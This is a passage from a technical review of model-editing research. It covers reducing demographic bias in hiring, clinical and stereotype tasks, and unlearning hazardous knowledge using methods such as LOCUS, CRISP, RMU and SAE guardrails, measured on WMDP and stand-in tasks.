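| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | −3.7 |

The two Gemma-3 models, which zeroing had left unable to give valid answers, lost the most. In settings where the models had shown no bias, affine editing changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. A stable average doesn't guarantee that the same people get interviews, so an employer would also need to check whether the edited model still prefers better-qualified applicants. The tests covered only two races and two genders, and most prompts had no detailed job description.

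### Race representations that depend on the prompt

An earlier study had less success transferring an edit from one setting to another. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, studied two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They invented applicants to universities and jobs, described their qualifications in a few numbers, and used names to suggest that each applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White. In the admissions task, Gemma accepted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants.

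Their bias score compares the model's decisions when the same qualifications appear under names from each of the four groups. A profile scores 0 if all four decisions agree and 50 if the model accepts two groups and rejects the other two. The overall score is the average over profiles. A model that rejects everyone also scores 0, so the researchers tracked acceptance rates too.

Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its admissions score from 13.5 to 19.6. Several other anti-bias instructions lowered the score to near zero, but only because Gemma then rejected almost every applicant. LLaMA often accepted everyone instead.

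Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search to find where the models represented race. This method copies part of one applicant's activation into another's and adjusts which part it copies until the decision changes as it would if the applicants had swapped names. The copied part is a subspace, or set of directions, and in Gemma they used 500 of the 2,048 available. Copying this subspace at the last token of the prompt gave the same decision as changing the name in up to 85% of test pairs.

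They then replaced each applicant's position in the subspace with the average over all races. In admissions, this lowered Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8 and raised the acceptance rate by 5 points. In hiring, with a subspace fitted to that task, it lowered the score from 8.6 to 5.3. Projecting the subspace out of the activation worked better in admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject everyone. Projecting out 500 random directions also made Gemma reject everyone, which suggests the damage came from removing so much of the activation.

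The next question was whether a subspace found with one admissions prompt would work elsewhere. The table gives the results of averaging over races in Gemma:

| Where the researchers used the subspace | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 |
| Admissions, with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 |
| Admissions, with the applicant's race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 |

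Only the transfer to hiring was a clear success. With a bulleted list, the bias score fell because the edited model rejected about 96% of applicants. With race stated openly, averaging the entire activation over applicants lowered the score about as much as the edit did and changed the acceptance rate slightly less, so finding the race subspace brought no benefit. The edit transferred even less well in LLaMA, where it reduced bias in the original admissions task but not in hiring.

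Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and took their directions from synthetic texts partly to see whether their own edit would have the same problem. Several differences could explain why it did not. Their models were several times larger, and they edited one direction per attribute at every layer and token, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of directions at one layer, at the last token before the answer. Nguyen and Tan also chose their directions for their effect on the decision, so the edited subspace may contain part of the decision itself, in a form that depends on how the prompt presents the applicant. Neither study varied these factors separately, so the cause is uncertain.

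### Race and gender stereotypes about jobs

In hiring, the researchers could count any difference in how the model treated otherwise identical applicants as bias. Shan and Mueller set a harder target, because their edits also had to preserve the model's ability to recognize which demographic group a name suggests.

The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or professions and asked it to write a label after each one. They then switched off up to 100 sparse autoencoder features per layer, chosen in one of four ways: by attribution, by correlation, by both methods, or by attribution but not correlation. In the table, bias is how far the model's answers about professions diverge from an even split.

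| Task used to find the features | Selection method | Recognition of names, before → after (%) | Change in bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | Attribution | 94.9 → 92.9 | −34.2 |
| Race of names | Both methods | 94.9 → 95.1 | +96.0 |
| Race of professions | Attribution | 94.9 → 94.3 | −23.1 |
| Race of professions | Correlation | 94.9 → 81.1 | +11.1 |
| Gender of names | Attribution | 87.3 → 88.0 | −6.1 |

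The best edit for race removed about a third of the bias and lowered name recognition by 2 points. Surprisingly, the researchers had found the features to remove using the names task, which the edit was not supposed to affect. Removing the features that both methods had picked nearly doubled the bias, though these had seemed like the safest choice because they were sensitive to race and also influenced the answer. Shan and Mueller suggest that these features are especially important to the model's stability, so it gives more extreme answers without them.

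The effects also differed greatly between professions, which the averages don't show. The race edit moved the answers for engineers, developers and sheriffs much closer to an even split, but moved those for janitors and carpenters further away. The gender edit left the answers for most professions unchanged, and most of its small benefit came from a few, such as cooks and chief executives.

The features attribution picked were hard to interpret. The most influential ones responded to dates, numbers, program code and scientific language, not to race or gender. Shan and Mueller think the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and links competence to particular groups. An engineer using SHIFT, in which a person chooses which features to remove by their apparent meaning, would probably have left them in. Features this general may also have other functions. On average, removing the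 features attribution picked made the model's output about 30% less predictable to a second language model, which can mean that the output's formatting had become irregular. For the best race edit, the figure was only 3.4%.

The result for race changed completely when the answer order was reversed and the model had to write the label before the word. Every set of features that the researchers removed then increased the race bias, and the model became worse at recognizing names. Like the bulleted list in the admissions task, the answer order has nothing to do with the people involved. An engineer therefore has to search with the right answer format as well as on the right task.

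The gender edit carried over to ordinary sentences. In the WinoGender test, a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and in 240 of the 720 sentences the pronoun conflicts with the occupation's usual gender. Removing gender features picked by attribution raised accuracy on those 240 sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%, and on the whole test from 78.5% to 81.4%. The other methods of selecting features did almost as well.

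### Prior collapse in predictions about education

The same approach had the opposite effect for education. Shan and Mueller asked the model which level of education each profession requires and compared its answers with US labour statistics. Removing the features picked by attribution increased the divergence by 75.5%, while removing those picked by correlation reduced it by 30.7%.

The researchers call the failure prior collapse. A prior is the answer a model would give without any information about the case, and here it was a bachelor's degree. Before the edit, the model assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25%. Afterwards it always assigned them a bachelor's. For counsellors, master's degrees fell from 75% of the answers to none, and bachelor's degrees rose from 25% to 86%. The edit had removed the information the model used to distinguish between professions,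 so it defaulted to the most common answer.

A simplified example shows why this increases the measured bias. Suppose the correct split for teachers is half bachelor's and half master's (an invented figure). The original answers have a divergence of

$$0.75\,\ln\frac{0.75}{0.5} + 0.25\,\ln\frac{0.25}{0.5} = 0.13$$

After the collapse, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.5)$, or 0.69. The answers are simpler and more uniform across professions, but much further from the correct split.

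When the researchers removed the features picked by correlation, the model's answers became more varied. It gave teachers a master's degree half the time, a bachelor's 38% of the time and a high-school education 12% of the time. It had previously given all lawyers a doctorate, but now its answers for them covered three levels. This brought the average closer to the official statistics, although more varied answers can also introduce mistakes about individual professions.

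A model needs to know more about a job to answer questions about education than about race or gender. If the target is an even split of races for every job, a model can approach it by ignoring the job. The right level of education depends on the job, so an edit that removes information about jobs will make answers about education worse. This may be why attribution helped with race and gender but not with education. Attribution picks the features that most influence an answer, whether they reflect prejudice or relevant knowledge.

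### Invented patients and real clinical notes

Clinical models also need knowledge that overlaps with demographics, since some conditions are more common in some groups. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for race features in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They ran hospital discharge summaries through each model and trained a simple classifier to predict whether a patient was Black or White from the resulting features. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

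In both models, the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When the researchers strengthened this feature while the models assessed whether patients might become belligerent, the share classified as at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening the corresponding feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. As in the hiring study, race never appeared as a factor in the models' reasoning.

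Switching the feature off worked well in a simple writing task. The researchers asked the models to invent 500 patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black. For comparison, they also tried telling the models not to base demographics on stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | Black patients, no change (%) | With the feature off (%) | With the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88 | 46 | 64 |
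| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85 | 52 | 71 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99 | 73 | 84 |

In all three cases, the edit lowered the share more than the instruction did. Ahsan and Wallace counted a lower share as better but set no target. That makes the results for gestational hypertension and fibroids harder to judge, because both conditions are more common among Black patients.

They then turned to decisions about existing patients. Using real summaries of hospital stays, they asked whether a patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. They excluded summaries that discussed the condition directly and made two versions of each of the others, changing only whether the patient was described as African-American or white. Another task used written scenarios in which every patient should receive pain medication.

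The researchers measured the log odds of a yes, which is the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". The racial gap in the table is the log odds for the Black version minus the log odds for the White version. The last column shows how much the log odds, rather than the gap, changed when the researchers switched off seven race features in the smaller model or nine in the larger one.

| Task | Model | Racial gap before the edit | Change in the output (%) |
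|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Risk of gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| Risk of uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9 |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3 |

A gap of 0.51 means the odds of a yes were about 1.7 times as high for the Black version of the same summary. In the pain task, the smaller model was more likely to give medication to Black patients, and the larger model to White patients. Switching off the race features barely changed these decisions. It narrowed the gap by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and had no effect in the other three tasks. Switching them off in five layers at once didn't help.

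An instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better, reducing the gap in four of the five tasks. In the cocaine task it overcorrected, and the model became more likely to say yes for White patients. The instruction therefore also needs testing on each task, but adding it takes almost no effort.

Ahsan and Wallace tentatively suggest that models represent race in one place in simple tasks, but that in realistic tasks this representation is dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts. For example, features that seem to represent a symptom or a drug may also carry information about race. Removing them could reduce the bias, but the model might miss medically relevant facts. A person also could not easily tell from the features' descriptions which clinical features were partly standing in for race.

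For a related reason, Ahsan and Wallace look for decisions that change when only the patient's stated race changes, in tasks where race should be irrelevant. This standard allows different overall rates when the patients' medical histories differ. They do not require demographic parity, which means equal rates of positive decisions for every group. Suppose a condition affects 6% of patients in one group and 3% in another (invented figures). A model that flagged the same share of both groups would have to miss cases in the first or raise false alarms in the second. Forcing equal rates can also lead a model to ignore symptoms that are more common in one group.

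### Switching off a few neurons

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) tried to limit the damage by zeroing only 1 to 40 neurons in models of up to 3 billion parameters. They fed each model pairs of sentences that differed only in a demographic term, such as "Christian" or "Muslim", and ranked neurons by how much their average activation changed. The method needs no training and runs on an ordinary graphics card.

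They measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, and its Spanish version, EsBBQ. Some questions can't be answered from the text, so the correct choice is the "unknown" option. In others, the text gives the answer, which may contradict a stereotype. A positive score means the model's answers lean towards stereotypes, a negative score means they lean against them, and zero is neutral. The table shows the English results for religion.

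| Model | Neurons zeroed | Score when the text gives no answer (%) | Score when the text gives the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

In the larger Llama model, zeroing 5 neurons made both scores slightly worse, but zeroing 20 brought both closer to zero. In the smaller model, zeroing 5 neurons improved one score and worsened the other, while zeroing 40 worsened both. The same edit could also have opposite effects on different texts. Zeroing 5 neurons linked to race made one continuation about a Black man and a police officer less violent, but introduced hostility towards a Latino family in another.

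Martra and colleagues attribute this to their ranking, which measures the size of a neuron's response but not its direction. Some of the chosen neurons may strengthen a stereotype and others suppress it, so the effect of removing them together depends on the mix. The researchers propose separating the two kinds of neuron by using sentence pairs where they already know which version produces the biased answer.

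Averaged over four edits, the smaller Llama model kept 99.5% of its performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning and text prediction. But 40 neurons are only 0.03% of the total, and removing so few might do little harm wherever they are. The experiments did not test removing random neurons, which could have shown how much of the change in the bias scores was specific to the chosen ones.

### Removing part of an attention head

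*Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) introduces ROBIN, a method that removes only part of the output of each of up to 20 attention heads. ROBIN ranks heads by how sensitive the model's predictions are to them on sentences that contain "he" or "she". For each chosen head, it finds the four directions in which the head's output changes most when the pronoun changes, then projects them out.

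Jahan mainly measured the WinoBias gap. WinoBias contains sentences about two people with different jobs and a pronoun that refers to one of them. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the model's confidence in the original pronoun and in the opposite one. The table compares ROBIN on 20 heads with zeroing 20 whole heads chosen using a similar ranking. Higher perplexity is worse, and only values in the same row are comparable.

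| Model | Gap before | Gap with ROBIN | Gap with heads zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity with ROBIN | Perplexity with heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46.0 | 19.1 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| DistilBERT | 10.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 14.5 | 25.2 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 71.4 | 75.6 | 96.3 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 126.2 | 135.3 | 311.9 |

In three of the models, ROBIN narrowed the gap about as much as zeroing did, and in most of them it did far less damage. The two rankings selected mostly the same heads, so the advantage came largely from removing only part of each head.

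It is less clear that the models became fairer. Jahan used WinoBias to choose the heads, fit the directions and measure the result, so the edit may work only on those sentences. BERT, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 moved slightly further from neutral on StereoSet, a separate test of how often a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite. The gap also counts every difference between "he" and "she" as bias, even when the rest of the sentence makes one of them more appropriate. A model could lower its gap by losing track of gender, much as the translation models described earlier did when researchers disabled the heads that read the pronoun. Jahan did not test whether the edited models could still work out who a pronoun referred to.

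*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audits a related method, DiffHeads, and illustrates how a bias score can improve for the wrong reason. DiffHeads looks for attention heads that contribute to biased answers but not to fair ones, then switches them off completely. The audit applied it to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counted as unfair if the model chose a group and as fair if it declined to choose.

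Alam chose heads in two ways for each model because the original description was ambiguous. In three of the four cases, switching them off increased the share of unfair answers by between 1 and 11 percentage points. In the fourth, the share fell by almost 13 points, but 25 of the 80 answers could no longer be classified. A team that looked only at the score could have deployed a damaged model, believing it was fairer.

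Editing random heads from the same layers gave widely varying results. In Qwen, the share of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100% depending on the random set, compared with 76% for the unedited model. The prompt had a much larger effect than the chosen heads. In a separate test on Qwen, removing the role-play instructions that encouraged biased answers lowered the unfair share from 97% to 18%.

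Alam used 60 questions to choose the heads, while the original work used 2,516, which could partly explain the failure. However, switching off the heads linked to fair answers made both models decline less often, so the experiment was large enough to detect some effects. Alam argues that methods based on paired sentences, such as ROBIN, have a similar weakness, because when only one word changes between two sentences, a head's response to that word is hard to distinguish from a response to bias. Alam did not test ROBIN.

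### When a model notices race less

All these edits assume that a model will be fairer if it uses race or gender less. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Aligned but Blind*. They compared the original Llama 3 70B with a version that its developer had aligned, meaning trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

The researchers asked the original and aligned models directly whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative qualities. The original model agreed about half the time and the aligned model 8% of the time. They then asked the models to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". A model with no preference would match "black" with the negative word 50% of the time. The original model did so 64% of the time and the aligned model 91%.

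Sun and colleagues examined the activations for "black" and "white" in smaller Llama 3 models during the matching task. The aligned model represented the words mainly as colours, while the original represented them about equally as colours and races. The researchers suggest that alignment trained the model to respond cautiously when it detects that a question is about race, but also made it less likely to detect this when the wording is ambiguous.

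To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". Strengthening the racial meaning of the words in this way reduced the share of biased matches in the smaller aligned model from 97% to 71%, with the largest effect in the early layers.

The result depends heavily on the ambiguity of the two words. When the researchers replaced them with names that suggest race, the aligned 70-billion-parameter model chose the biased match only 38.5% of the time. When they specified that the words meant colours, it did so 94% of the time, almost the same as with no clarification. Some of these matches may therefore reflect associations with the colour black, such as the usual colour of a revolver, although the answers could still reinforce a racial stereotype.

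The objection is weaker in the hiring tests. If an edit removed every trace of race, two applicants who differed only in race would be identical to the model, and it could not treat them differently. A partial edit is riskier, because the model might stop recognising that race is involved but still respond to it by another route. One result from Shan and Mueller fits this pattern: removing race features picked by correlation cut the recognition of names by 14 points and made race bias worse. But their most harmful edit, which nearly doubled the bias, left recognition intact, so a loss of recognition can't be the only way an edit increases bias. An engineer can check for the problem by testing the edited model with indirect associations as well as pairs of applicants.

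### What the successful cases have in common

The clinical study gives the clearest evidence that the effect of switching off features depends on the task, because the same models were used in its successes and failures. Switching off one feature changed how often a model invented a Black patient, but switching off that feature and several similar ones hardly changed the model's decisions about existing patients. The feature directly influenced the race of an invented patient, which was part of the output, whereas an existing patient's race was part of the input and could affect a medical judgement through many intermediate steps.

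Affine editing worked for hiring, even though hiring resembles the second task in taking a name as input and producing a decision. The edit may work better the less the model needs the information it removes. A CV screener can treat everyone as being at the midpoint between two groups and still compare their experience. In the education task, the edit removed information about professions that the model needed to answer. The explanation for the clinical result is similar if the features that encode race also encode medical facts.

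These studies also used different types of edit. Karvonen and Marks moved activations along a complete direction at every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace switched off a few features whose descriptions mentioned race. The bias in the clinical decisions may have passed through parts of the activation that those features did not cover. Both studies used pairs of texts that differed only in a demographic signal, so researchers could apply the affine edit to the hospital summaries without changing the test. If the racial gap closed and the diagnoses stayed accurate, the choice of edit would have been the main problem. If the gap remained, or the model began to miss real cases, entanglement would be the better explanation.

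## Removing a capability while keeping its neighbours

In the clinical studies, information about race was hard to separate from medical knowledge. Dangerous capabilities are similarly hard to separate from legitimate ones, because they share knowledge and steps. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that knows how to make a virus spread more easily. Removing this knowledge may also make the model worse at explaining how the immune system responds to a virus.

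Removing a single fact from a model, such as which sport an athlete plays, means breaking one link between a name and a sport. Removing a skill is a larger task because the model has to become unable to combine many facts and steps, many of which also have harmless uses.

Even single facts differ in how cleanly a developer can remove them. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits behind facts about invented authors. Facts that were easy to remove relied on short pathways in the early and middle layers, while hard ones relied on longer pathways closer to the output. Averaged over four unlearning methods, the forgetting score was 57.8 out of 100 for an ordinary set of facts and 43.7 for the hard ones. The score on facts the model should have kept also fell, from 66.7 to 64.3. The researchers did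 not test whole capabilities, but a capability that draws on many facts will probably include some that are hard to remove.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to find the shared parts directly in *CLUE*. They trace one circuit for the unwanted material and another for an ability the model should keep, then work out how the neurons in each combine. Suppose the unwanted circuit needs neurons A and B together, and the useful one needs B and C together. Removing A disables the first circuit and leaves the second intact. But if the unwanted circuit works with either A or B, the engineer has to remove both, and the useful circuit loses B. They use a logic solver to find conflict neurons, such as B in the second case, and retrain them on both kinds of material. If only the unwanted circuit needs a neuron, they train it solely to forget. This removed more hazardous knowledge and preserved more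 useful ability than earlier localisation methods. However, the protected abilities included recognising sentiment and resolving pronouns, which have little in common with virology.

### What WMDP measures and why researchers use stand-ins

WMDP, the usual test of whether hazardous knowledge has been removed, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers edit an open model, typically Zephyr-7B, and report its accuracy on WMDP and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ideally, accuracy on WMDP falls to 25%, the score from guessing, and accuracy on MMLU stays the same.

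A WMDP score can overstate what a model knows. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* that a small Gemma model answered 44% of the biology questions correctly, but only 13.5% correctly in all 24 orders of the answer options, so they tested their edits on those questions alone. The score can also understate what a model knows after an edit. After an edit with RMU, the standard method that scrambles activations on unwanted material, the model chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%, so some of its wrong answers may have come from a bias toward option A rather than lost knowledge.

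Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether a model could guide someone through a dangerous procedure. Testing that would require experts and hazardous material. Proud and Fram avoided training on such material by removing harmless abilities instead, including the ability to program in Perl. With a programming language, researchers can also run the model's programs to see whether they work. Sondej and colleagues chose Python as a stand-in because prediction error on code gives a clear signal for comparing methods. But nobody knows whether hazardous and ordinary virology overlap more or less than two programming languages do.

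### Removing Perl from Qwen3-8B

Proud and Fram wanted Qwen3-8B to lose Perl but keep Python and Bash, two languages that share many programming concepts with it. They gave the model 33 Perl problems and had it write four programs for each. Before the edit, 124 of the 132 programs passed their tests, a pass rate of 0.939. The researchers measured removal as the share of this ability that the model had lost:

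$$L = 1 - \frac{\text{pass rate after the edit}}{\text{pass rate before the edit}}$$

The target was an $L$ of 0.50. To allow for measurement error, they required at least 0.56, which meant at most 54 working programs. Besides the limit of 0.10 on losses in Python and Bash, they required prediction error on ordinary text to rise by less than 0.05 nats, or about 5% in perplexity. The model also had to keep writing complete replies, because a model that writes nothing fails every Perl test even if it still has the skill.

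In the run described earlier, in which RMU trained all 36 layers, the pass rate fell from 0.455 at step 367 to 0.114 at step 373, or from 60 working programs to 15. A developer aiming for about 54 working programs would have had to stop at the right point within those six steps. Other runs also showed sudden losses.

Proud and Fram tested whether the probability that the model assigned to correct Perl code could serve as an early warning. Developers can measure this probability without running any programs, but it was a poor guide to the skill. They compared two methods at the same drop in probability. With RepNoise, which pushes activations towards random noise, $L$ jumped in one step from about 0.6 to between 0.76 and 0.93. With NPO, which treats the unwanted answers as negative examples, $L$ was only 0.08 to 0.15.

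All five runs that trained only layer 6 reached the Perl target within the damage limits, while wider edits did so in at most two runs out of five. In preliminary trials, a model edited at layer 6 still wrote recognisable Perl that failed its tests, while wider edits often produced truncated or empty replies. The depth of the edit mattered as well as its width, since training layers 4, 7 and 11 together caused no steady decline. The researchers picked layer 6 with hindsight, so another skill might need a different layer.

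The same comparison went better for facts about film directors. Every choice of layers gave at least two clean stops out of five, and layer 6 again gave five out of five. This fits the idea that a skill is harder to remove cleanly than a set of facts. But the two experiments used different training settings, and the researchers chose the Perl stopping points afterwards from saved copies of the model.

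A developer would normally have to decide during training when to stop. When Proud and Fram tried this with all 36 layers, three of five runs damaged Bash too much before they reached the Perl target. They then added Bash to the material that training was supposed to protect, but all five new runs still damaged Bash too much before reaching the target.

### Locating hazardous knowledge with LOCUS

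LOCUS, a method from Das and Roy, gave more encouraging results. It locates the components behind a capability, estimates the directions that carry it, and then edits the model while avoiding directions that other abilities depend on.

To locate the components, the researchers pair each hazardous question $x_h$ with a harmless question $x_b$ on the same topic. They copy a component's activation from one run into the other, in both directions, and measure $s$, the score of the correct answer minus the average score of the wrong ones. The component's importance is

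$$C = \big[s(x_h) - s(x_h \text{ with } a_b)\big] + \big[s(x_b \text{ with } a_h) - s(x_b)\big]$$

averaged over pairs, where $a_h$ and $a_b$ are its activations on the two questions. A component scores highly if the hazardous answer suffers without its usual activation, and if that activation raises the score on the harmless question. The search starts with whole layers, continues to smaller parts of the best ones, and ends with individual weight matrices. Within these, a gradient estimate selects 1% of the weights for later training.

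The researchers next collect the differences between the paired activations and find the few directions that account for most of them. They estimate a second set of directions from ordinary text and remove any overlap from the first set. If the columns of $Q$ are the remaining directions, each selected weight matrix becomes

$$W' = W(I - \lambda QQ^{\top})$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the edit. As an invented example, suppose the capability lies along (0.6, 0.8) and ordinary abilities lie along (1, 0). Removing the overlap leaves (0, 1). At full strength, the edited matrix treats an activation of (3, 4) as (3, 0), so ordinary abilities keep their information, but part of the hazardous signal survives with them. The overlap in this example is 0.36, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means complete overlap. In the real models it was between 0.19 and 0.32.

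The last stage trains the selected weights for 100 steps to make the model worse at answering hazardous questions. Before each update, the researchers subtract the part of the gradient that would most affect ordinary abilities.

LOCUS was tested on Qwen3-8B (about 8 billion parameters), Gemma-3-4B (about 4 billion) and Phi-4-mini (about 3.8 billion). The table compares it with a method that alters internal representations. WMDP scores are averages over the three subjects. Retention is the share of original performance that remains on five general tests, including MMLU and text prediction.

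| Model | WMDP before (%) | WMDP after LOCUS (%) | Retention with LOCUS (%) | WMDP after comparison method (%) | Retention with comparison method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 38.9 | 95.8 | 42.9 | 94.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.7 | 39.9 | 95.1 | 43.3 | 93.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 56.7 | 40.7 | 95.5 | 43.7 | 93.7 |

Since guessing scores 25%, LOCUS removed between half and five-eighths of the knowledge the test could detect. The researchers also tried gradient ascent, which trains the whole model to do worse on hazardous material. It lowered Qwen3-8B's WMDP score to 39.8%, with a reported retention of 87.4%. The true damage may have been greater, because the five individual test scores in the paper give an average retention of about 79%. The same calculation for LOCUS matches its reported retention.

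LOCUS was also selective between hazardous subjects. When the researchers targeted biology in Qwen3-8B, its biology score fell from 64.8% to 37.8%, while its cybersecurity and chemistry scores each fell by less than a point. They made a separate edited model for each subject, so these results don't show how removing all three from one model would affect its other abilities. They also didn't report how well the model answered ordinary biology questions, which are the closest to the knowledge they removed.

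Locating the components contributed most to the result, because skipping that stage worsened the trade-off between removal and retention more than skipping either of the others. Protecting ordinary abilities during the edit helped less, raising retention from 94.8% to 95.7% at a WMDP score of about 43%.

The edit slowed recovery but did not prevent it. After 100 steps of retraining on 100 biology questions, Qwen3-8B's score rose to 58.4%, compared with 64.5% after gradient ascent.

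### Suppressing sparse autoencoder features

The directions in LOCUS need not have a recognisable meaning. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features often have one, which might help an engineer check that an edit targets only hazardous knowledge. But the first test of SAE features on WMDP, by Farrell and colleagues, gave discouraging results.

One feature responded to text about natural selection and adaptation, including a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model still answered that question correctly with a probability above 99%. The answer changed only when they clamped the feature at around −20, and the model then chose one particular wrong option with equal confidence. The clamping seemed to push the model towards a different answer rather than make it forget the right one.

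With 10 to 20 features, the researchers lowered WMDP scores about as much as RMU did, but with more damage to unrelated multiple-choice questions. To test whether the features' own directions mattered, they pushed the activation along a random feature's direction whenever a chosen feature was active. This removed much less knowledge in one Gemma model but worked equally well in the other. In the second model, the chosen features may have served only to detect biology, with any large disturbance then being enough to remove the knowledge.

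Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) made this detection step explicit in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*. Their dynamic guardrail looks at the whole input before changing anything. It computes

$$\rho = \frac{\text{tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

and clamps the features only if $\rho$ exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at a level that 5% of ordinary texts exceed. Suppose it is 0.2. A history question with 50 tokens, 4 of which activate a chosen feature, has a $\rho$ of 0.08, so the model answers it normally. If 20 tokens activate one, $\rho$ is 0.4, and the guardrail clamps every chosen feature throughout the input.

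The guardrail reduced Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 100% to 29.6% on 522 biology questions that the model had answered correctly whatever the order of the answer options. Accuracy fell to 50.0% with RMU and 59.2% with the earlier clamping method. With each method, the model kept at least 99% of its accuracy on selected MMLU questions, but these covered history, geography, computing and human ageing, so a guardrail that disabled most of biology could have passed. The guardrail still outperformed RMU when the researchers chose features simply by searching their descriptions for "Biology".

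A test on Harry Potter gives better evidence of precision. The guardrail lowered the model's score on questions about the books by 95% without reducing its score on related material from a fan encyclopedia. But the guardrail works only at run time, so it can protect a model that people use over the internet but not one they can download.

CRISP, a method by Ashuach and colleagues, changes the model's weights to suppress features. The researchers select features that are active more often and more strongly on hazardous texts than on harmless texts from the same field. They then train the model to suppress these features on hazardous texts while leaving its activations on harmless texts unchanged. A feature that helps with both kinds of text can therefore remain active on the harmless ones.

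The test also covered capabilities close to the one being removed. The hazardous texts were research abstracts on advanced virology, the harmless texts covered general biology, and the questions testing retained knowledge came from school and college biology exams. Fluency, scored from 0 to 2, measures how well the edited model writes about both harmless and sensitive topics in the field.

| Model | Version | Hazardous biology (%) | Ordinary biology (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency |
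|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

In Llama, CRISP removed slightly more hazardous knowledge than RMU and lowered the score in ordinary biology by 2.7 points, while RMU lowered it by 9.1. Most of this difference does not show up in the MMLU scores. The loss of fluency is more worrying. After RMU, the Llama model continued a harmless sentence about viral replication with broken fragments. After CRISP, the continuation was coherent, but the model's fluency score was still 38% lower than the original model's.

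The results for cybersecurity were less clear. CRISP lowered Llama's score from 41.0% to 29.4%, compared with 33.7% for RMU, but it also lowered MMLU by 2.3 points, while RMU left MMLU unchanged. The feature descriptions weren't always reliable. One feature selected in Gemma had a label about flowers but also responded to viral replication, so an engineer who relied on the labels might have left it out. Ashuach and colleagues did not test whether retraining or a determined attacker could recover the knowledge.

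RMU's results in these studies show how much a comparison depends on the damage limit. On Gemma-2-2B, RMU left accuracy at 50% when Muhamed and colleagues required the model to keep 99% of its MMLU performance. Ashuach and colleagues allowed more damage, and RMU brought accuracy close to chance while MMLU fell by 3.5 points. The two studies also used different test questions, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

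### Deleting single weights

Sondej and colleagues found signs that the size of the edited parts matters too. In early experiments, they tried to remove Python from a model with 14 million parameters by deleting the neurons that were most active on Python and least active on ordinary text. Deleting single weights instead, ranked by the product of the activations before and after each weight, was "dramatically better".

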